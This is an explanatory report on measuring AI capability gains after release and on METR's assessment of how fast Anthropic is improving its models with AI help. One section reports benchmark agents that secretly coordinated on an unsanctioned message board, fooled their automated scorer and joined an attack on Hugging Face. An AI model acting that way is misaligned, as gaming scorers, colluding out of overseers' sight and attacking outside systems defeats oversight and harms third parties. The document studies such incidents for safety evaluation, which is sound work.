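One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked solutions that spell out the reasoning. The language model PaLM came in versions with 62 and 540 billion parameters, both trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times (540/62) as much computation to train. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting raised the smaller version's score by more than switching to the larger version did. The compute-equivalent gain from prompting was therefore at least about 9, with no change to the weights.

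The table gives more of their estimates, each for the test on which the technique did well.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (mathematics) | about 9 | none | 10 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt (language understanding) | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions (programming) | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
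| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers (mathematics) | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Toolformer, a model trained to use five tools (facts, mathematics, dates) | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20, but results varied widely between tasks. Toolformer did not translate noticeably better with a translation tool, so its gain on that task was 1. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 when people rated how well it followed them, but little or no gain on many other language tests.

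Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running experiments, and the researchers who reported those results may have chosen tests that favored their techniques. A very large gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. The measure doesn't work for tasks that a bare model can't attempt, such as playing Minecraft.

The gain can also change with model size. Chain of thought, for example, usually helps larger models more. For training methods, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for scale by defining the gain as a function of the computing budget instead of a single number. Otherwise, a method that works better at larger scale can look as if people keep improving it.

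Even a modest gain can make a forecast wrong. The invented developer forecast a score of 63 per cent, with a range from 49 to 77. On the same two curves, a technique worth five times the training computation would raise the expected score to 82 per cent, and one worth ten times would raise it to 87. If someone discovers such a technique a month after release, the system exceeds its estimate without further training.

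### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Epoch AI measured the gains of reasoning models in the same unit. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's models to their pretraining computation, and estimated from it that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much computation to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Other pairs of models and two mathematics tests gave gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

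Part of that gain came from training the models to reason, which changed their weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking on the same weights, so Epoch could separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking for longer. The two contributed about equally, or roughly a factor of three each if the total gain is tenfold. Epoch regards these figures as highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from.

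The harness can affect results as much as the model does. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared 18 models on a public leaderboard that runs the same model in different harnesses. In the strongest cases, switching from a general harness to one built for the test gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They equate this saving with about two years of ordinary progress in the cost of running models. But one specialised harness improved some models' results and worsened others', and a harness built for a single benchmark may not help elsewhere.

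METR (2026) found no such advantage on its own tasks. It compared its standard harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of samples, essentially a tie. GPT-5 had the longer horizon with Codex in only 14.5 per cent. METR notes that people mostly use these tools interactively, whereas its tasks run without anyone checking in. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present.

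### Longer runs

A user can also give a model more tokens per task, which lets it explore further and recover from its mistakes in one long attempt, or make several shorter attempts. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the 80 per cent time horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the institute raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI had measured under the lower limit, which was one doubling every 4.7 months.

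The token budget affects the measured rate of progress as well as the level of capability, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who raised the limit halfway through a series of tests could mistake the effect for faster progress, while one who kept the low limit would underestimate how fast models were improving.

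Results on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, show the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The number of steps they completed rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau observed. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59 per cent. New models made a larger difference. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the 32-step attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges and found that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

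Many users can afford these budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

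Extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times its usual budget in Claude Code, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

### Stored memory

A system that keeps notes can improve from day to day while its weights stay fixed. Davidson and colleagues describe two early designs. Reflexion shows the model its previous attempt and the outcome, has it write what it could have done better, and adds that to the prompt for the next attempt. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves each piece of working code to a library and builds complicated actions from simpler ones already in the library.

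A test before release usually starts with an empty memory, so it measures a system that keeps notes between jobs at its weakest. Evaluators can repeat the test after the system has done 10, 100 and 1,000 related jobs, and again after clearing its memory. The difference between the scores just before and after clearing measures how much the notes contributed. The practice jobs must not include the test tasks, or the system may have stored the answers.

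### Groups of agents and the Hugging Face attack

Most benchmarks give each agent its own task and score it alone. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and intended each to work in isolation, but in July 2026 a large number of them began to work together, with a result that went beyond what such tests measure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

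About 1,200 agents made contact through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together to fool the automated scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent issued hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. The agents adopted shared signals such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other, but coordination sometimes failed and they came into conflict. Some ran experiments that could ruin their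 own chances but would give the others information.

The investigators judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Sharing findings can make this possible. Suppose, for example, that a project needs three separate discoveries, and any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each. A lone agent makes all three about once in a billion attempts. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is 70 per cent, so a group that shares its findings gets all three about a third of the time.

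That judgement does not come from a controlled comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the messages rather than the number of agents. One of the investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only weeks earlier, but a time horizon measures performance on separate runs and does not predict what a thousand agents can do when they communicate.

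Evaluators could measure the effect of cooperation directly in a sealed environment. They would give one group of agents a shared channel and isolate the agents in an equally large group from one another. Both groups would get the same total number of tokens, and evaluators would compare the best result from each. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show whether the advantage grows with group size. Evaluators would also need to check the logs for contact between the isolated agents, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact either.

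### When the weights do change

In the review by Davidson and colleagues, later fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. In one method, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the solutions, and the model trains on those that work. This used about 0.04 per cent of the original computation and had a compute-equivalent gain of over 22, though only compared with a model that had not been fine-tuned for programming. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it this way, so the original developer may never learn of the gain.

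In continual learning, a system keeps updating its weights from the work it does. Each update creates a new version, so the release test measured weights that are no longer in use. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual gain. Suppose a system gains half a point a week on the 500-task test, whose smallest detectable gain was 5.3 points. Weekly comparisons are unlikely to detect the gain, but after about eleven weeks a comparison with a saved copy of the release version usually will. The developer therefore has to keep that copy in working order.

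### Testing a released model again

Re-testing starts with a fixed set of private tasks and a complete record of the first test's conditions, including the exact version of the weights. At each later date, evaluators run the tasks twice. The first run repeats the original conditions, and a change in score beyond ordinary noise means the weights or the software serving the model have changed. The second run uses the best tools, prompts and harness then available, at several token budgets. If only the second score has risen, the gain comes from better use of the same model. Evaluators should choose the new setup using separate practice tasks, as METR does.

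Developers can schedule retests according to how much improvement the original estimate allowed for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after pretraining improve efficiency threefold each year. At that pace, efficiency doubles in seven to eight months, so a developer whose estimate allows for a doubling should test again within that time. Improvements arrive unevenly, so a new tool, a memory feature, a large price cut or a round of fine-tuning should also prompt a test.

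Incidents can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. After the Hugging Face attack, according to The Decoder, METR proposed that independent reviewers establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the behaviour emerged suddenly or came from particular training runs. METR says a full review could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish basic facts. For capability estimates, reviewers can then create a new task based on what the system unexpectedly did and run older versions on it to find out when the ability appeared.

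Gains can also be checked in real work. In a METR study that began in August 2025, 57 software developers listed their upcoming tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The difference in average completion time measures how much the tools help in practice. But METR (2026) reports that recruiting and keeping participants became harder as coding agents spread. If the developers who gain most from AI are the ones who refuse to work without it, the study will underestimate the benefit.

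### Task horizons in real research

AI companies have begun to publish records of what agents achieve inside their own research departments. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

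That month the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's benchmark through the Epoch Capabilities Index gives horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts.

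Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold, or about two doublings.

The choice of an 80 per cent success rate matters even more. The horizons can be estimated roughly by fitting METR's success curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. Between March and October, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to the pace on benchmarks. These estimates are uncertain because each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to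 estimate them. Still, the same records can show near-stagnation or fast progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

High success rates are hard to reach in real work partly because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to the model. In the earlier example, a model's four-hour horizon falls to 48 minutes at 80 per cent success. If 15 per cent of its assignments are too unclear for anyone to complete, it must complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Its 80 per cent horizon then drops to about 10 minutes, although its ability is unchanged. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and says uncertainty about the adjustment does not change his main conclusions.

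One could reply that benchmarks and records of messy work measure different things. METR (2026) warned that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Benchmark designers also mostly choose tasks that a computer can score. Naam makes this point too, and considers it a reason to trust the companies' records more. But those records cover many kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

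The mix of tasks also changes over time, because researchers decide what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they learn which jobs suit an agent, success rates rise without any gain in capability. If they respond to better agents by delegating harder work, a real gain can disappear from the figures. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. It also says that an AI classifier judged success and that OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome.

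Naam's data are good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours does not mean an agent can do several hours of a researcher's work unsupervised. They are much weaker evidence about whether capability is growing more slowly than forecast, because the tasks, the researchers' habits and the models all changed together. A company could separate these effects by drawing a random sample of its researchers' real assignments, having experts time and grade them, and rerunning the same sample with each new model.

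## Finding the cause of faster progress at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The effects of better models, new tools and changed work habits are hard to separate even with a company's own records, which outsiders rarely see. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to many of its records. METR concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size, and Anthropic's safety policy depends on both.

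### A threshold defined by pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic meets one of the policy's thresholds when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this threshold as AI speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

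The threshold exists because of recursive self-improvement (the "RSI" in Rodriguez's title), in which each model helps build the next. If a company gives a model more of its coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and takes on even more of the work. Each round leaves people less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

Anthropic meets the threshold only if its pace of progress doubles and AI is the reason. A company that doubled its pace by building much larger data centres would not qualify. The slope ratio measures the change in pace but not its cause. To find the cause, someone has to estimate how fast the company would be improving today without help from AI, which nobody can observe.

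### Estimates from February to October

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by fully automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its employees used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A small sample is weak evidence even if everyone in it agrees. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 18 per cent of the staff would say it can.

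METR also criticised the reasoning for not considering the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field. It asked Anthropic to improve the survey and to report more leading indicators, which would change before the danger arrived. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the case relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

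According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Two later system cards gave figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz relays in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Because the Opus figure is only a lower bound, these figures don't show that the pace rose between the cards.

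Both figures were higher than at least one informed forecast. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff wanted to learn whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November.

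The evidence came from about fifteen interviews with key staff and a large set of internal records. METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes:

- benchmark and index scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts spent on running agents;
- past measurements of algorithmic efficiency and of how well Anthropic used its data and computers;
- training computation in each of several fields;
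- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- lines of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results.

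Bot Mutiny also describes the limits on METR's independence. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

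### How much faster

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's index, the AECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the fits that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, so the later pace would be about 28.5 points a year, with an interval from 22.5 to 42.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer version of the result, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. That two-year baseline includes some months before April 2024, when progress across the industry sped up, according to Epoch AI. Those slower months make the latest year look a little more exceptional. For its overall judgement, METR uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, which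 largely avoids the problem.

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks. When METR varied its analysis choices, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

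The assumption about task difficulty can change whether progress seems to have sped up. Suppose three successive models score 50, 90 and 99 per cent on a test. With the S-shaped curve from item response theory, the step from 90 to 99 per cent is a 9 per cent larger gain in ability than the step from 50 to 90, so progress seems to have sped up. If task difficulty follows a normal distribution instead, the curve looks almost the same on a graph, but the later step is 18 per cent smaller. The two curves differ most near the top of a test, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

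The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If understated figures made Anthropic's old pace look too slow, 1.9 is too high. If other developers' scores partly reflect tuning for the tests, their models are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress, and the lower ratio deserves less weight.

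Most of the METR staff on the project estimated a speed-up of about 2x, based on all the evidence, including material that Anthropic later redacted. They said a true figure nearer 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
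| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise) |

### What the unreleased models added

METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of them were better than any model the public had seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

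The extra models matter more for the shape of the trend than for the ratio. Mowshowitz concedes that, with released models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Assuming an old pace of 15 points a year, the table compares a single jump of 6 points in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a pace that doubled in October 2025.

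| Date | Points above the old line after one jump | Points above the old line if the pace doubled |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 7.5 |
| July 2026 | 6 | 11.3 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 15 |

The two explanations' predictions differ by 1.5 points in April, too little to distinguish from the ordinary scatter between models, and by 9 points in October. Three strong models between July and October are therefore good evidence against a single jump, and METR found a lasting change more plausible once it had their scores. But they are not three independent confirmations, because models that a company builds within a few months may share a training recipe or even an earlier training run, so one lucky choice could raise all their scores.

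Unreleased models also need a date. Brinsa reports that METR could use the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. Released models need to be dated the same way. If an analyst dated the models at the start of the later line by public release and those at its end by internal use two months before release, twelve months of progress would appear to take ten, and the line's slope would be a fifth too steep.

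### Computation, hiring, data and breakthroughs

METR had reasons to doubt that any large acceleration was possible. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on larger training runs. A big rise in the pace would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

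METR is confident that faster growth in training computation, the most obvious candidate, was not the cause. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but growth at the old rate only sustains the old pace of progress. Suppose training computation quadruples each year and each quadrupling adds 8 points to the index. Computation then contributes 8 points a year both before and after progress sped up. It could raise the pace only if it began to grow by more than a factor of four each year.

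METR found it harder to dismiss hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez's summary, METR reasoned that any of them may have started the speed-up, but they can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is persuasive for a single breakthrough or a new body of data, which would normally raise scores once and then leave the pace of progress much as it was.

The argument is weaker for hiring, because people who joined in 2025 were still working there in 2026. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But hiring alone would probably explain a doubling only if the company had grown enormously. If research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, because they share computers and sometimes duplicate each other's work, doubling output takes four times as many people. METR had Anthropic's headcount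 records and could compare hiring with the change in pace.

METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026.

### The case for AI as the main cause

Staff described how AI could speed up research. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that a single idea used to take a day or two to implement, so colleagues left some experiments undone. With AI assistance, they tested far more ideas. The company's research had sped up mainly in this way, with people still directing the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

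Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, so readers can't tell how much of it rests on direct evidence of AI's effects and how much on ruling out other causes. Ruling out other causes would be a weak basis on its own, because AI would get credit for the effects of any cause that METR had overlooked. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The percentage is also ambiguous, because causes of this kind multiply each other's effects. Suppose AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and a larger staff makes it 1.25 times as fast, so that together they double the pace. Without AI, the pace would be 1.25, so removing AI would eliminate 75 per cent of the speed-up. Without the extra staff, it would be 1.6, so removing them would eliminate 40 per cent. These shares add up to 115 per cent, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

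### How fast employees felt

Employees reported much larger effects than METR found. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how much AI sped up their own work. In October, the average estimate for the most capable internal model was a speedup of about 12 times. A few months earlier, the average for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that, according to The Indian Express.

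Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, with 55 days of hands-on work and 45 days of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the hands-on work 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 50 days. Employees could therefore correctly report a 12-fold speedup in their own work even though the project finishes only about twice as fast.

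In the same example, a sixfold speed-up would cut the project to 54 days, and doubling that speed-up to twelvefold would save fewer than 5 more days. The rise in the poll answers between the two models could therefore have come with hardly any change in the company's pace. The polls can't establish that AI doubled the pace, but the answers are consistent with a doubling, and METR describes the interviews and surveys together in the same way.

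### Objections to the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". The redacted material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

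Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

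Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be true of the overall conclusion, since METR reached it after seeing all the evidence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Readers without access to that evidence have good reason to accept that the pace of progress rose, because the published index results suggest it, but much less reason to accept a particular figure for AI's share.

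Another objection is that the index measures well-specified tasks, which a person or a computer can score clearly. METR lists this focus among the reasons its estimate could be too high. It is uncertain how far the speed-up extends to broader work, and Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks gives some reason for doubt. METR also notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, so the estimate could also be too low.

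The ratio also depends on the earlier rate, which may have been unusually low. Benjamin Todd had already noted that Anthropic was lagging on Epoch AI's index. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year and it had temporarily slowed to 15, the recent pace of 28.5 points would be only 1.4 times normal. That would weaken the case for a change in how Anthropic does research, but the latest models would be just as capable and the company would have no more time to prepare for the next ones.

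METR also gives reasons why its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and Anthropic was still automating more of its research. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computation would prevent further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this assessment, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

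### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

On 5 November, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

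According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version of the August risk report was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

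An estimate of 1.97 gives almost no assurance that the true figure is below 2. If the indicator was as uncertain as METR's later index estimate, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 was about 46 per cent, before allowing for Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high. Readers could not tell from the public statement "not yet by a factor of 2" how close the estimate was to 2.

The result also depends on AI's share of the speed-up. The table shows how fast progress would be, relative to the earlier rate, if only AI's part of the speed-up had occurred. This separate calculation treats AI's share as a simple fraction of the increase.

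| Total pace compared with before | AI causes 60% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 3.0 | 2.20 | 2.60 | 3.00 |

At METR's central figures, AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to double it. That is well within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so AI alone may or may not have doubled the pace. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the report together with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

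Anthropic's position changed within days. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a further amendment, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

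Zinner points out that the card and the filing can both be right, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Relying on expectations also avoids the delay involved in measuring any trend. If scores had been rising by 15 points a year and typically strayed from the trend line by 1.5 points, a doubling of the pace would take about three months to push a new model's score outside the 90 per cent prediction interval. Ruling out a one-off jump would take longer. A company that waited for that evidence might already be using its next model to develop the one after it.

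A determination based on expected models is harder for outsiders to verify. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted the details, so readers can't compare the forecasts with later results. On 5 November, McCandlish had promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against the policy. The analysis would be most useful if it gave the forecasts behind the determination, with ranges and dates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that by 30 November the company had also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve future ones.

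## Deciding what to do when a gain exceeds the estimate

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone expected the advance. When a version scores above its prediction interval, its developer must also decide how to respond, often with a release date approaching and the cause still unknown. A sensible order is to confirm the result, widen the forecast, test for related dangerous abilities, and then decide whether to continue, restrict the system or stop.

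### From a surprising score to a decision

Evaluators check the result by rerunning the old and new versions of the model under matched conditions and looking for contamination, cheating and changes to the test. This can take weeks, so the developer has to decide who may use the model in the meantime. The cautious choice is to treat the gain as real until someone finds another explanation, which means evaluators keep their access while the developer holds off on wider internal use and any release. The check needs a deadline because otherwise a team that dislikes the result can keep asking for reruns.

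If the result holds up, the developer can no longer safely plan around the old prediction interval. In the invented example, scores rose by 4 points a version, and the trend line gave 70 for the tenth version, which scored 80. The eleventh should score about 74 if the tenth was just lucky, 84 if there was a lasting one-off jump, and 82 if the pace has doubled and the tenth was also somewhat lucky. With 7 points either way for ordinary scatter, the range runs from 67 to 91, while the old interval stopped at 81. The developer should prepare safeguards for a score of 91, and can narrow the range once another version or two shows which explanation is right.

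An unexpected gain in a harmless ability can be a sign of a gain in a dangerous one. For example, a model that has become much better at repairing software may also have become better at breaking into it. Developers should first check the dangerous abilities that draw on the same skills, and those in which the previous version was already close to a threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four dangers to check. Models might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. They might also carry out sabotage where people rely on them heavily, or automate research. For the last danger, Anthropic currently tests only whether models can automate AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. An unexpected gain in this ability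 is therefore a reason to run the other tests sooner.

The right response depends on how the harm would happen. If the danger comes from customers, the developer can vet users, block certain requests or release the model to only a few partners. These measures don't prevent theft of the weights, which can happen as soon as training produces them, so the developer needs to improve security or delay training until the security is ready. A model can also do damage inside the company without being released, and the developer can address this by limiting the model's permissions and the work that staff give it. Stopping a training run makes most sense when the next checkpoint might have an ability that the present safeguards can't contain. If every dangerous ability is still far below its threshold, the developer may only need to make a new forecast.

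### Warning levels and safety margins

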